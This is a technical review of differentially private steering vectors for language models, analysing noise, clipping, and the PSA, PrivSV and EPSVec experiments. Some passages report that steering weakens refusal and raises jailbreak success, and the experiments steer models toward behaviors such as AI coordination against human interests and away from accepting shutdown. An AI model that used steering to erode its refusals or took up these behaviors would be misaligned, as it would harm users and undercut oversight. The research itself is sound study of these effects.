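Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, directly tested noise perpendicular to a steering vector, though not for privacy. They made steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each, then used trait classifiers to compare the outputs on 100 prompts. The average difference over ten random vectors was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention.

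This supports the idea that sideways noise leaves the target behavior alone, but the test was easy to pass. The steering vectors kept their raw length, so the added vector may have been short by comparison, whereas the hospital's sideways noise is 2.6 times as long as the push. The classifiers may also have been insensitive. For sentiment in Llama, two steering vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave nearly the same scores, which could mean neither vector changed the measured sentiment much. In a separate test on familiar kinds of prompts, the random vector changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

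The most informative test compared the steering vector with a random vector of equal length at right angles to it. The test measured how far each vector moved the logits, the raw scores a model gives every possible next token. Depending on the trait, the random vector moved the logits 54% to 84% as far as the steering vector did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen. Noise at right angles to the steering vector can therefore change what the model writes while the trait score stays the same.

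Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that about 94% of Llama's activation space has no effect on the output. They based this on the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts. But 200 activations can span at most 200 of the 4,096 directions, so most directions would appear inert even if the model used them. The logit results suggest that many of the supposedly inert directions do affect the output.

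Refusal seems fairly robust to random vectors. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions had no visible effect on refusals at a dose below the length of the activations. At a dose above it, one of the three partly broke refusal, and the model gave wrong answers on 16 of 30 test items. Three directions are enough for only a rough estimate, at best, of the dose at which refusal starts to fail.

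Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations near the start of six models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured how far the activations near the end moved. Small rotations had little effect in any direction. At every angle in the example they plot, from Gemma-2-9B, two meaningful directions (wealth and gender) had more effect than random ones for a majority of inputs (at least 63%).

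They also fitted a formula in which the response to a disturbance v depends on the sum of wᵢ|⟨fᵢ, v⟩|^p over the model's feature directions fᵢ, with weights wᵢ. At p = 2 and equal weights, only the total length of the disturbance matters. At higher p, the model responds less to a disturbance spread thinly over many features than to one of the same length concentrated on a few. The typical value of p was about 2.3 for directions made from contrasting prompts, as steering vectors are. They fitted the formula to pairs of directions. If it also held for 4,096 equally sensitive directions, Gaussian noise would have to be about 1.6 times as long as a push along one feature to have the same effect, so spreading the disturbance over many features would give only a little protection.

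*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that small changes to the residual stream barely affect the output inside a flat region but can change it a lot at the region's boundary. A prompt on which the model is close to refusing may be near such a boundary, so noise that has no effect on most prompts could change whether the model refuses that one.

Older comparisons of random and meaningful vectors have mixed results. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that a random vector changed the model's predictions more than a vector for anger did. But *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites Gurnee's finding that random errors changed predictions less than equally large errors made by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features.

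Noise made of real features probably does more damage than Gaussian noise. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gradually amplified the features in a steering vector that had little to do with the target concept, and steering success generally fell. Because those features come from the training examples, they lie along directions the model uses. The result is therefore better evidence about messy data than about privacy noise.

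### Side effects on refusal

Steering a model toward one behavior can change another, most clearly its willingness to refuse harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters toward behaviors such as sycophancy and self-awareness, without adding privacy noise. Depending on the behavior, attempts to get around the models' refusals succeeded up to 57 percentage points more often or up to 50 points less often. Refusals of harmless requests shifted too. *Steering Externalities* (2026) offers the explanation that benign steering shrinks the safety margin by moving the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones.

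In the five models larger than 3 billion parameters, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any fixed direction. At that cosine, the fitted lines give a shift of about 0.6 percentage points per unit of multiplier for Llama 7B and 3 percentage points for Qwen 32B, if the random vector is as long as the vectors Li and colleagues used.

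This estimate could be too low. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their vectors, the side effect shrank by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. Most of the side effect must come from other directions, or from later layers that rebuild the refusal component.

Still, Gaussian noise is unlikely to affect any one safety mechanism much. Over 4,096 perpendicular directions, the largest component of the hospital's noise is typically about 0.075, less than a sixth of a push of 0.5. The true vector μ is the larger danger. If it weakens refusal, the private vector will too, because the noise leaves μ's component in that direction almost unchanged.

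Li and Kasneci show that developers can restore much of the lost refusal. Their method searches for a single direction whose removal restores refusal while preserving the steering effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the average attack success rate from 1.5% to 12.5%, and the correction lowered it to 2.3%. The hospital could run this search on its noisy vector without any further loss of privacy, provided that it used only public prompts. However, Li and Kasneci worked with noise-free vectors, and the search may work less well when it starts from a vector that is mostly noise.

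### Why a larger multiplier doesn't help

The multiplier λ scales the whole vector, so λv contains a push of λm and sideways noise of λσ√d, and their ratio doesn't depend on λ. If m = 0.5 and activations have length 50, then at λ = 20 the push is 10, a fifth of the activation's length, and the sideways noise is 25.6, about half of it. Ordinary steering at the same λ would add only the push.

The side effects also grow faster than the push. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering raises a model's prediction error on ordinary text roughly in proportion to λ² when λ is small. If adding a small vector x raises this error by ½xᵀHx, where the matrix H measures how sensitive the model is in each direction, then the privacy noise raises it on average by ½λ²σ² times the sum of H's eigenvalues. Doubling λ therefore quadruples the error added by the noise while only doubling the push.

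Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that at very large λ, the next-token scores of a standard transformer depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. For the hospital, one random noise draw would then mostly determine the output. A noise-free vector can be scaled up much further. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the anger vector still steered effectively when scaled up to make up around 90% of the activation.

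The noise also does not average out over a long answer, because the chatbot adds the same noisy vector at every token, which makes the error a constant bias. Fresh noise at each token would average out, but each token would then be a new release from the patients' data and use up more of the privacy budget.

Steering at several layers does not improve the ratio of push to noise when the total privacy budget is fixed, at least if later layers pass the vectors on unchanged and the true directions agree. Goel and colleagues add separate noisy vectors at five layers, 11 to 15. Under these assumptions, the five pushes would add up to 2.5 and the independent noise vectors to only √5 · 1.28, or about 2.9, which is a much better ratio than with one layer. But the five releases use five times the privacy budget. With the total ε fixed and split equally, each layer needs about five times as much noise,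 and the ratio ends up √5 times worse than with one layer. If the hospital instead treats the five vectors as a single long vector and adds noise once, each layer needs only √5 times as much noise for the same total ε, and the ratio is the same as with one layer.

### A condition for harm

Let p be the push along μ that the behavior needs, and τ the longest sideways disturbance the model tolerates at that layer. The hospital needs a λ with

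λm ≥ p and λσ√d ≤ τ

Such a λ exists only if σ√d/m ≤ τ/p. The noise therefore does harm when

σ√d / m > τ / p

λ and the clipping scale C don't appear in this condition because each multiplies m and σ by the same factor. The last column of the table above gives the left side, which is 6.4 for a true mean of length 0.2, 2.6 for length 0.5 and 1.3 for length 1.

The steering strength in *Rule vs. Consequence*, about 14% of the activation's length, gives a rough estimate of the right side. With m = 1, the model would have to tolerate sideways noise of 18% of the activation's length. With m = 0.5 it would be 36%, and with m = 0.2 about 90%. Random vectors shorter than the activation left refusals intact in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, so by that standard the first two cases are safe and the third is borderline. Fluency probably degrades at lower noise levels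 than refusal does, because random vectors change the logits even when the target behavior stays the same.

Steering may still work well when the mean is short. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. A behavior with a small m may need only a small p, so the hospital has to measure both.

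The most direct way to satisfy the condition is to lower σ. Calibrating the noise exactly lowers σ to 0.0134, which reduces the ratio for m = 0.5 from 2.6 to 1.7. Doubling the number of records halves the ratio at a fixed ε and δ. For given m, p and τ, the number of records the hospital needs to satisfy the condition grows only as √d, whereas the number needed to make the privacy error as small as the sampling error grows in proportion to d. But τ varies from prompt to prompt, so a vector can satisfy the condition on typical questions and violate it on those where the model was already close to changing its answer.

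## Gaussian noise on steering vectors: the PSA experiments

Private Steering for LLM Alignment (PSA), Goel and colleagues' algorithm, adds the same level of noise as the hospital, σ = 0.02 in each coordinate. In 4,096 dimensions, this makes the noise perpendicular to the steering direction larger than any shift the vector can produce along it. The experiments test whether real models tolerate this noise.

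### The algorithm

For each chosen layer, PSA starts from the usual difference vectors, one per private example, and replaces each vector x with

x / max(C, ‖x‖)

PSA rescales any vector longer than the threshold C to length 1 and divides shorter ones by C, so their lengths are below 1. It then averages the n results and adds Gaussian noise, using the classical formula with a sensitivity of 2/n.

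Setting C to the length of the longest difference vector would leak information about the example that produced it, so Goel and colleagues suggest tuning C or estimating it from a small public dataset. Tuning it on the private examples would use privacy budget that the stated ε doesn't include.

In the 7-billion-parameter models, Goel and colleagues steer at five middle layers, 11 to 15. They fix σ at 0.02 and δ at 1/(5n) and work out ε from those, so a smaller dataset gets a weaker guarantee, not more noise. The privacy budgets of the five layers add up:

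| Behavior | Examples (n) | ε per layer | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Myopic reward | 950 | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.94 | 4.7 |
| AI coordination | 360 | 1.08 | 5.4 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 1.32 | 6.6 |

Because everything after the noise is post-processing, the same guarantee covers any number of queries, and the developer can calculate it before deployment.

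Adding the five budgets overstates the privacy loss. The five vectors can instead be treated as one long vector, which a single record can move by at most √5 · 2/n. Balle and Wang's exact condition then gives a total ε of about 0.5 for the datasets with 1,000 examples and about 2.0 for corrigibility, at the same total δ. The experiments therefore used more noise than the stated budgets require.

The total δ is a weaker part of PSA's privacy guarantee. Five layers at δ = 1/(5n) each add up to 1/n, which is large enough to permit publishing one random record in full. PSA doesn't publish records, and its noise supports a much stronger guarantee. With 1,000 examples, the five vectors together satisfy ε = 1 with δ below one in a million.

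### Multiple-choice results

The examples are questions with two answers, one of which shows the behavior. They come from Anthropic's evaluations of advanced AI risks, in the version that *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* used. Myopic reward means preferring short-term gains, AI coordination means siding with other AI systems over human interests, and corrigibility means accepting correction. Goel and colleagues define survival instinct, despite its name, as acceptance of being shut down.

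The main PSA tests use λ = 1, which steers toward the named behavior, so a higher score for sycophancy or hallucination means a more sycophantic or less truthful model. These tests can show how much steering survives the noise, but they don't test whether private steering makes a model safer.

Goel and colleagues tested PSA on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. They compared it with the unsteered model, with ordinary steering by the average difference, and with a variant that steers along the main direction in which the difference vectors vary. They report that PSA came close to ordinary steering and consistently beat the unsteered model in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but they don't claim this for Gemma. They describe the loss in performance as minimal. However, Yang, Cheng and colleagues reran PSA at ε = 2 in *PrivSV* and measured a refusal accuracy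 of 47.7% in Mistral, compared with 70.1% for the unsteered model.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Llama scored 0.3 to 1.2 points lower with PSA than with ordinary steering for all seven behaviors. Losses that small hardly matter, but their consistency suggests they are real. Ordinary steering could itself lower the score by more than that. The ordinary refusal vector lowered it from 63.6 to 59.5, and the PSA version lowered it to 58.3.

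Goel and colleagues also reversed the vectors (λ = −1) to steer away from each behavior. In Llama, ordinary steering lowered the rate of the targeted answer by an average of 4.5 points and PSA by 3.5, so PSA retained 78% of the effect. They write that PSA outperforms ordinary steering in this direction, but in Llama it did so only for hallucination and refusal. In Qwen, PSA had the lower rate for five of the seven behaviors. However, ordinary steering in Qwen raised the rate for five behaviors when it should have lowered it. For survival instinct, ordinary steering raised the rate from 32.0% to 52.7%, and PSA still raised it to 52.2%.

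### Separating noise from clipping

PSA differs from ordinary steering in more than noise, because it also clips the difference vectors and divides them by C. To isolate the noise, one has to compare vectors that went through the same clipping and rescaling. Goel and colleagues ran Llama both ways, with σ = 0 and with σ = 0.02, at four thresholds. These are the accuracies at C = 10, in percent:

| Behavior | Untouched | No noise | σ = 0.02 | Share of effect retained |
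|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 65.3 | 67.1 | 66.1 | 43% |
| Hallucination | 82.2 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 66% |
| Refusal | 69.7 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 62% |
| Survival instinct | 45.0 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 106% |
| Myopic reward | 79.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 104% |
| AI coordination | 22.8 | 36.2 | 35.8 | 97% |
| Corrigibility | 79.7 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 101% |

Goel and colleagues report accuracies but don't calculate the shares, which can be worked out with the formula given earlier. The noise lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. For AI coordination and corrigibility, steering gained more than 10 points, and almost none of that gain was lost. For sycophancy, steering had gained only 1.8 points, so a loss of 1 point removed more than half of the effect. Averaged over the seven behaviors, steering gained 5.9 points without noise and 5.3 with it, so the noisy vectors kept about 90% of the gain.

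This is the paper's best evidence that the noise does little harm. It fits the argument that a behavior depends on a few directions and is little affected by most of the sideways noise. But the paper doesn't report how much the accuracies vary across noise draws, and a difference of about a point could easily be chance. For instance, survival instinct scored 3.3 points higher with noise than without at C = 15, but 2.3 points lower at C = 25.

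The losses from noise are small at C = 10 but larger at C = 20 and C = 25. Over all seven behaviors, the noisy vectors kept about 95% of the noise-free gain at C = 15, 82% at C = 20 and 66% at C = 25. A larger threshold C shrinks the rescaled difference vectors, and with them the push m, while the noise stays at 0.02, so the ratio σ√d/m rises. The shorter vector also steers less even without noise. From C = 10 to C = 25, the average gain fell from 5.9 to 3.5 points without noise and from 5.3 to 2.3 points with it.

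### Turning up the noise

In a separate series, Goel and colleagues raised σ from 0.02 to 0.08 in Llama. Accuracy fell for every behavior, by anything from 0.9 points for AI coordination to 7.8 for sycophancy. The average gain over the untouched model went like this:

| σ | Sideways noise per layer | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.28 | 4.1 |
| 0.04 | 2.56 | 3.4 |
| 0.06 | 3.84 | 1.2 |
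| 0.08 | 5.12 | −0.9 |

Doubling the noise once lowered the score by 0.7 points, and doubling it again lowered it by another 4.3. At σ = 0.08, the model scored worse with steering than without it on four of the seven behaviors. This roughly matches the condition for harm, which predicts little damage while the sideways noise stays within what the model tolerates and rapid damage beyond that. Llama's limit seems to be above σ = 0.04 in this set-up.

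Goel and colleagues don't state the clipping threshold for this series, and its results at σ = 0.02 match none of the four thresholds they tested separately. For AI coordination, accuracy is 29.3%, compared with 31.5% to 35.8% in the other runs. The limit is therefore approximate.

One example shows a failure that multiple-choice scores can leave undetected. With the sycophancy vector at σ = 0.02, Llama correctly named the capital of France. At σ = 0.06, it responded to the same question with more questions, about the country's currency, language, population and area, even though its average accuracy on the behavior questions was still above the untouched model's. Ordinary fluency appears to break down before the steering effect disappears, as expected from noise that mostly points in directions other than the steered one.

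For the hospital, the gap between σ = 0.02 and σ = 0.08 is not large. With a thousand examples and five layers, the classical formula requires this increase in noise to lower the total ε from about 2 to about 0.5, and Llama loses all useful steering as a result. Exact accounting would help, since it gives a total ε of 0.5 with σ at only 0.02.

### Open-ended text

Choosing between two printed answers is an easy test for a steered model. Goel and colleagues also had Llama write free answers and asked GPT-4 to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each one showed the behavior. They conclude that PSA's text is almost as good as that of ordinary steering. Applying the formula for the share of effect retained to their ratings, which they don't do, gives a stranger picture:

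| Behavior | Untouched | Ordinary steering | PSA | Share of effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.45 | 1.57 | 1.47 | 17% |
| Hallucination | 3.92 | 4.04 | 3.94 | 17% |
| Refusal | 7.86 | 7.98 | 7.88 | 17% |
| Survival instinct | 6.12 | 6.50 | 5.92 | −53% |
| AI coordination | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 67% |
| Corrigibility | 4.74 | 4.94 | 5.42 | 340% |
| Myopic reward | 1.86 | 2.22 | 3.56 | 472% |

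PSA's ratings are close to those of ordinary steering for most behaviors, but for sycophancy, hallucination and refusal they are even closer to those of the untouched model. From these three rows alone, one could say that the noise removed five sixths of steering's effect.

That would be a mistake too, because there was hardly any effect to remove. Ordinary steering raised the ratings by between 0.06 and 0.38 on a ten-point scale. Suppose a test has 50 questions and individual ratings typically differ from their average by 2 points. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.4, which is larger than any of the gains from ordinary steering. A difference of 0.02 would amount to one answer rated one point higher. Braun and colleagues found that individual answers can also move in the opposite direction from the one the vector is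 meant to produce.

Even without privacy noise, the variant that steers along the main direction of the difference vectors left five of the seven ratings below the untouched model's. The effects are too small and inconsistent for the ratings to support either a loss of almost nothing or a loss of 83%. PSA's rise of 1.7 points for myopic reward is the only shift in the table that looks large enough to be more than chance, and it exceeds what ordinary steering achieved.

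The ratings also don't measure the quality of the text. GPT-4 is instructed to rate only how strongly an answer shows the behavior, so a clumsy or repetitive answer can get the same rating as a fluent one. The sample answers in the paper read well. Asked about surgical masks that keep wizards' magical energy from leaking out, Llama steered toward hallucination treated the premise as true with both the ordinary vector and the private one. Goel and colleagues print no answer from the unsteered model for comparison.

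### When noise seems to help

PSA sometimes scored higher than ordinary steering, and Goel and colleagues give refusal and corrigibility as examples. They mistakenly claim that the noise barely changes the vector's direction, but they also suggest that the noise may sometimes shift the activations in a better direction. That is possible but unlikely to explain much of the improvement, because the noise along any one direction is typically 0.02, which is small compared with a push of 0.5.

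Their ablations suggest a different cause. With clipping and rescaling held fixed, adding noise lowered Llama's refusal accuracy by 1.7 to 2.8 points at all four thresholds. Noise changed corrigibility accuracy by 0.1 points at C = 10 and lowered it by about half a point at the other three thresholds. If PSA beats ordinary steering on these behaviors in Llama, the advantage must come mainly from clipping and rescaling, which a developer could use without adding noise. Clipping keeps a few unusually long difference vectors from dominating the average, and dividing by C changes the steering strength, which may have been too high or too low before.

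The free-text ratings for corrigibility probably rose for some reason other than the direction of steering. Adding the private vector raised the rating from 4.74 to 5.42, but subtracting it also raised the rating, to 5.40. (The paper's table for reversed steering gives the untouched rating as 74.74, evidently a misprint for 4.74.) If the vector worked by pushing the model toward corrigibility, subtracting it should lower the rating. The ordinary vector also raised the rating in both directions, to 4.94 when added and 5.08 when subtracted. The apparent retention of 340% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the steered direction. Either the untouched model happened to get a low rating, or any disturbance makes Llama's answers look more corrigible to GPT-4.

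Goel and colleagues also cite Jain and colleagues' finding that noise can improve instruction tuning. But Jain and colleagues add the noise during training, when the weights can adjust to it, whereas PSA adds one fixed noisy vector to a trained model whose weights no longer change.

### The membership test

Goel and colleagues also tested whether an outsider can tell from the steered model's text whether the data contained a particular record, with and without the noise. They planted canaries, which are made-up records that an attacker later looks for, in the hallucination dataset. In one canary, the question is where the fictional place Velora is, the word "Vessel" is included as a cue, and the answer is the invented name "Vastraa". In each trial, they flipped a coin to choose which of two invented answers went into the data. The attacker then prompted the steered model with the cue 100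 times and counted how often the first answer appeared. If the count was above 40 for Llama or 70 for Qwen, the attacker guessed that the data contained the first answer.

The error rates over 1,000 trials give an empirical ε, a measure of how much privacy loss the attack reveals:

ε = max( ln[(1 − δ − FPR)/FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR)/FPR] )

where FPR is the rate of false positives and FNR the rate of false negatives. Goel and colleagues report an empirical ε of 4.0 for Llama and 6.0 for Qwen with ordinary steering, and 0.6 and 1.6 with PSA. In Qwen, the attack on ordinary steering raised a false alarm in 2% of cases and missed the canary in 0.5%. With PSA it raised a false alarm in 9% and missed half of the canaries. The noise therefore has a purpose. Ordinary steering vectors can reveal their training examples to someone who sees only the chatbot's answers, and PSA makes that much harder.

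The exact values are less trustworthy. The formula gives about 5.3, not 6.0, for ordinary steering in Qwen. For PSA in Llama, where the false positive rate was 10%, it gives 0.6 only if the attack missed more than 80% of the canaries, so the 0.6 may be an error.

The attack on PSA in Qwen also succeeded more often than the noise should allow. With 1,000 examples, five layers and σ = 0.02, the noise limits any attacker to about 54% correct guesses when the two possible datasets differ in one record, but the reported error rates correspond to about 70% correct guesses. Reaching 70% would take datasets that differ in at least six records, or trials that reuse the same noise draw. The guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between trials that share a noise draw.

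Goel and colleagues take the low empirical values as a sign that real protection is better than the theory guarantees. One attack can't establish that, because a low value may only mean that the attack was weak. Someone who obtained the steering vectors themselves would also have more information than someone who saw only the text generated with them.

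## Compressing steering vectors and adding public data

PSA adds noise to all 4,096 coordinates of a layer's steering vector. A developer can limit the harm from this noise by estimating fewer coordinates or by taking part of the vector from public data. PrivSV, which Yang and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, does both. It scores far above PSA on most behaviors, but much of the improvement seems to come from the public data.

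### How PrivSV builds a vector

Yang and colleagues consider a hospital that computes steering vectors from patient records and sends them to the outside company that runs the chatbot. The hospital doesn't trust the company, so it adds the noise before sending the vectors.

PrivSV starts with ordinary steering vectors for layers 15 to 20, joined end to end. In Mistral-7B, this gives 6 · 4096 = 24,576 coordinates. A small neural network, the encoder, compresses them into a code of 64 numbers. PrivSV adds noise to the code, and a decoder expands the result back to 24,576 coordinates.

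The noise Z has a probability density proportional to e^(−ε‖Z‖), so its expected length is the number of coordinates divided by ε. At ε = 2, noise on the full vector would have an expected length of 12,288, or about 5,000 per layer, which is a hundred times the length of an activation of length 50. On the compressed code, the expected length is 32. The length of Gaussian noise, which PSA uses, grows only as the square root of the dimension, so PSA would gain less from compression. When Yang and colleagues tested the noise without compression, accuracy was between 44% and 56% for all seven behaviors in both Mistral and Qwen, about the same as guessing.

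To train the encoder and decoder, the paper adds the decoded vectors to a model's activations and measures how well the steered model answers labeled public examples that resemble the target task. It then adjusts both networks to improve that score. The examples come from Wikipedia, but the paper doesn't explain how Wikipedia text became labeled examples of a behavior such as refusal.

The last step blends the decoded vector X′ with a reference vector X_r. GPT-4 writes synthetic questions with the format and topics of the real ones, for instance whether an AI should support a user's belief that conflicts with well-known facts. The model's activations on these questions give X_r, and the final vector is αX′ + (1 − α)X_r. Yang and colleagues choose α to minimize

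α² · (m′² + m′)/ε² + (1 − α)² · mε²

where m is 24,576 and m′ is 64. The solution is

α = mε⁴ / (mε⁴ + m′² + m′) = 393,216 / 397,376 ≈ 0.99

at ε = 2. The reference vector therefore gets a weight of only 1%, and it outweighs the private one only when ε is below about 0.64.

The first term of the objective is the expected squared length of the noise. The second is supposed to measure the error from using the reference vector, but Yang and colleagues assume its form instead of deriving it. The accuracy of the synthetic questions doesn't depend on the hospital's privacy budget, so that error shouldn't depend on ε. If the reference vector were a distance of 20 from the true one, and the decoder preserved the length of the noise, the best α at ε = 2 would be about 0.28.

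### Metric local privacy

PrivSV's ε has a different meaning from PSA's. Metric local privacy requires, for any two input vectors x and x′ and any output y,

P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·‖x − x′‖) · P[M(x′) = y]

The protection depends on how far apart the two vectors are. At ε = 2, the probabilities can differ by a factor of 1.2 for vectors 0.1 apart and by a factor of almost 500 million for vectors 10 apart. Measuring activations in different units would change ε without changing the privacy.

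This can make the guarantee much stronger or much weaker than central DP with the same ε. If the vector is an average of a thousand differences, each clipped to length 1 at every layer, replacing one patient's record moves the whole six-layer vector by at most 0.005. A metric ε of 2 would then give that record as much protection as an ordinary ε of 0.01. But PrivSV doesn't clip, so nothing limits how far one unusual record can move the average.

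Another problem is that PrivSV adds the noise to the code, so the guarantee applies to distances between codes, not between the original vectors. If the encoder stretches distances by a factor of 10, a stated ε of 2 is 20 for the original vectors. Training rewards stretching because longer codes stand out better from noise of a fixed length. Yang and colleagues state the guarantee for the original vectors but mention no limit on how much the encoder can stretch distances.

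Training also uses some of the privacy budget. By the paper's accounting, k passes over the private vectors use up to kε, so ten passes at ε = 2 would use up to 20. The paper doesn't report the number of passes, and elsewhere it gives the total as ε alone. The bound of kε also leaves out the encoder's weights, which are trained on the raw vectors.

### Results at ε = 2

Yang and colleagues used the same seven behaviors as Goel and colleagues and averaged each private result over ten runs. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B, in percent:

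| Behavior | Untouched | Ordinary steering | PSA (rerun) | PrivSV without noise | PrivSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70.3 | 74.6 | 63.5 | 75.6 | 55.6 |
| Hallucination | 71.2 | 84.4 | 77.7 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| Refusal | 70.1 | 83.8 | 47.7 | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| Corrigibility | 72.5 | 84.2 | 55.7 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| AI coordination | 25.0 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Survival instinct | 54.0 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 88.1 | 83.9 |
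| Myopic reward | 54.0 | 63.2 | 57.3 | 95.9 | 58.7 |

PrivSV performed about as well as its noise-free version on refusal and corrigibility, which the paper highlights as showing minimal loss, but it retained only 11% of the noise-free effect on myopic reward. On sycophancy, it scored almost 15 points below the untouched model, about the same as uncompressed noise. Averaged over the seven behaviors, PrivSV gained 21.7 points with noise and 32.4 without, retaining about two thirds of the effect. The PSA rerun gained nothing on average, while ordinary steering gained 15.2 points.

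PrivSV's advantage over PSA is much smaller in open-ended text. GPT-4 rated refusal at 7.88 out of 10 for the unmodified model, 7.92 for PSA and 7.99 for PrivSV. The corrigibility rating rose from 3.92 to 4.92 with PSA and 4.91 with PrivSV.

Yang and colleagues also report that PrivSV resists a membership attack better than PSA, with an empirical ε of 1.0 compared with 1.6, but their error rates don't support this. The attack on PrivSV raised a false alarm in 29% of cases and missed 18%, which gives an empirical ε of about 1.4. If members and non-members are equally common, the attack was correct 76.5% of the time against PrivSV and 70.5% of the time against PSA.

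### Why PSA did so badly in the rerun

Goel and colleagues reported that PSA consistently beat the untouched Mistral model. In the rerun, PSA scored 22 points below that model on refusal and 17 points below it on corrigibility.

More noise could explain part of this. Goel and colleagues stated a total ε of 4.7 for refusal, because that dataset has only 408 examples. If the rerun lowered the total to 2 and divided it among five layers in the same way, the noise per coordinate would rise from 0.02 to about 0.047 for refusal, and to 0.066 for corrigibility. But in the original experiments, Llama's refusal accuracy was still 71.8% at a noise level of 0.06, above the untouched model's 69.7%. Mistral would have to be much more sensitive to noise than Llama for noise alone to cause a drop of 22 points.

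The tests also seem to differ. For the untouched Qwen model, the two papers' scores are within about 2 points of each other on five behaviors. But Goel and colleagues report 41.3% on corrigibility and 32.0% on survival instinct, while Yang and colleagues report 67.3% and 51.0%. These scores involved no private method, so the questions, the prompts or the scoring must have differed.

Tuning could matter as well. Yang and colleagues don't report the clipping threshold, noise level or layers they used for PSA. They built their own vectors from layers 15 to 20, while Goel and colleagues steered at layers 11 to 15. Finding the cause would require running PSA's clipped vectors without noise in the new set-up. If refusal stayed near 48%, the set-up would be the cause. The rerun is evidence that PSA can fail badly when someone else implements it, but it doesn't establish that Gaussian noise was the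 reason.

### How much PrivSV owes to the private examples

PrivSV starts from ordinary steering vectors, but it produced large gains on two behaviors that ordinary steering barely changed. In Qwen, ordinary steering raised hallucination accuracy from 32.4% to 32.8%, while PrivSV raised it to 96.4%, or 96.2% without the reference vector. On AI coordination, the unmodified model scored 9.5%, ordinary steering 9.0% and PrivSV 87.9%. The private average alone had almost no effect on these behaviors, so the gain probably comes mostly from training the encoder and decoder on public task feedback.

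A decoder could achieve this without using the private data. It could learn to ignore the code and always return the vector that works best on the public examples. That vector would be perfectly private with respect to the patients and might steer very well, but the hospital could get it without contributing any records.

The experiments with codes of different sizes make this more plausible. With 1,024 numbers instead of 64, the expected noise length at ε = 2 rises from 32 to 512. Accuracy on AI coordination in Mistral fell from about 88% to 51.8%, but it was only 54.4% at that size without any noise. Most of the loss therefore came from training a larger code, and noise 16 times as long made little difference. Either the decoder mostly ignores the code, or the encoder stretches codes so far that the noise hardly matters. The private data would contribute little in the first case, and the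 guarantee would be weaker than stated in the second. (The same table gives PrivSV 97.9% on survival instinct with 64 numbers. That is the refusal score from the main results, where survival instinct has 83.9%.)

The effect of the reference vector is also unexplained. In Mistral, the compressor alone reached 85.4% on refusal, and adding the reference vector with the calculated weight raised this to 97.9%. A weight of 1% could make such a difference if X_r is much longer than X′, which is possible because Yang and colleagues make X_r from activations rather than from differences between activations.

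The paper has no baseline that uses only public data. A fair baseline would give the encoder a steering vector made from the synthetic questions and keep the training and blending the same. Only the improvement in accuracy over that baseline would show what the private examples add.

### Private vectors for imitating a dataset

*EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does separate the private contribution from the public one, although its goal is to generate synthetic text that resembles a private dataset. The method gives a model a general description, such as "movie review with a positive sentiment", has it write examples, and subtracts the activations for these examples from those for real private reviews. What the model has already learned about movie reviews largely cancels, so the private data supplies only the difference.

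The rest of the method is similar to PSA. In Llama-3.1-8B, they clip each difference to length 5.5, average 500 of them per class at each of layers 18 to 21, and add Gaussian noise. They scale each noisy vector to length 1, multiply it by 1.4, and add it to the activations at every token.

The prompt also contains two example reviews written by the model. To choose them, the algorithm counts each private review as a vote for the most similar of many candidates, then adds noise to the vote counts before picking the winners. This selection uses only 0.1 of the total ε.

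Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure the result with MAUVE, a score of up to 100 for how closely the distribution of generated text matches that of real text. These are the scores for IMDb movie reviews:

| Prompt | No private vector | With private vector (total ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 19.2 | 48.2 |
| Two privately chosen examples | 28.6 | 67.8 |

The private vector adds 29 points in the first row and 39 in the second. Since the prompts are the same with and without it, this is good evidence that a noisy average of a few hundred private texts can carry useful information. Real reviews scored 89.3. Increasing the total ε to 5 raised the score only to 72.3, and for academic peer reviews the score was 33.0 at both budgets.

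The closer match in style didn't improve every result. A sentiment classifier trained on the synthetic IMDb reviews labeled 86.3% of real reviews correctly when the prompts contained only the two examples, but 84.7% when the private vector was added. The experiments didn't test refusal or any other safety behavior. According to Banayeeanzade and colleagues, the method works best when the model has already seen similar data or when public data is available, so a hospital with very unusual records might gain less.

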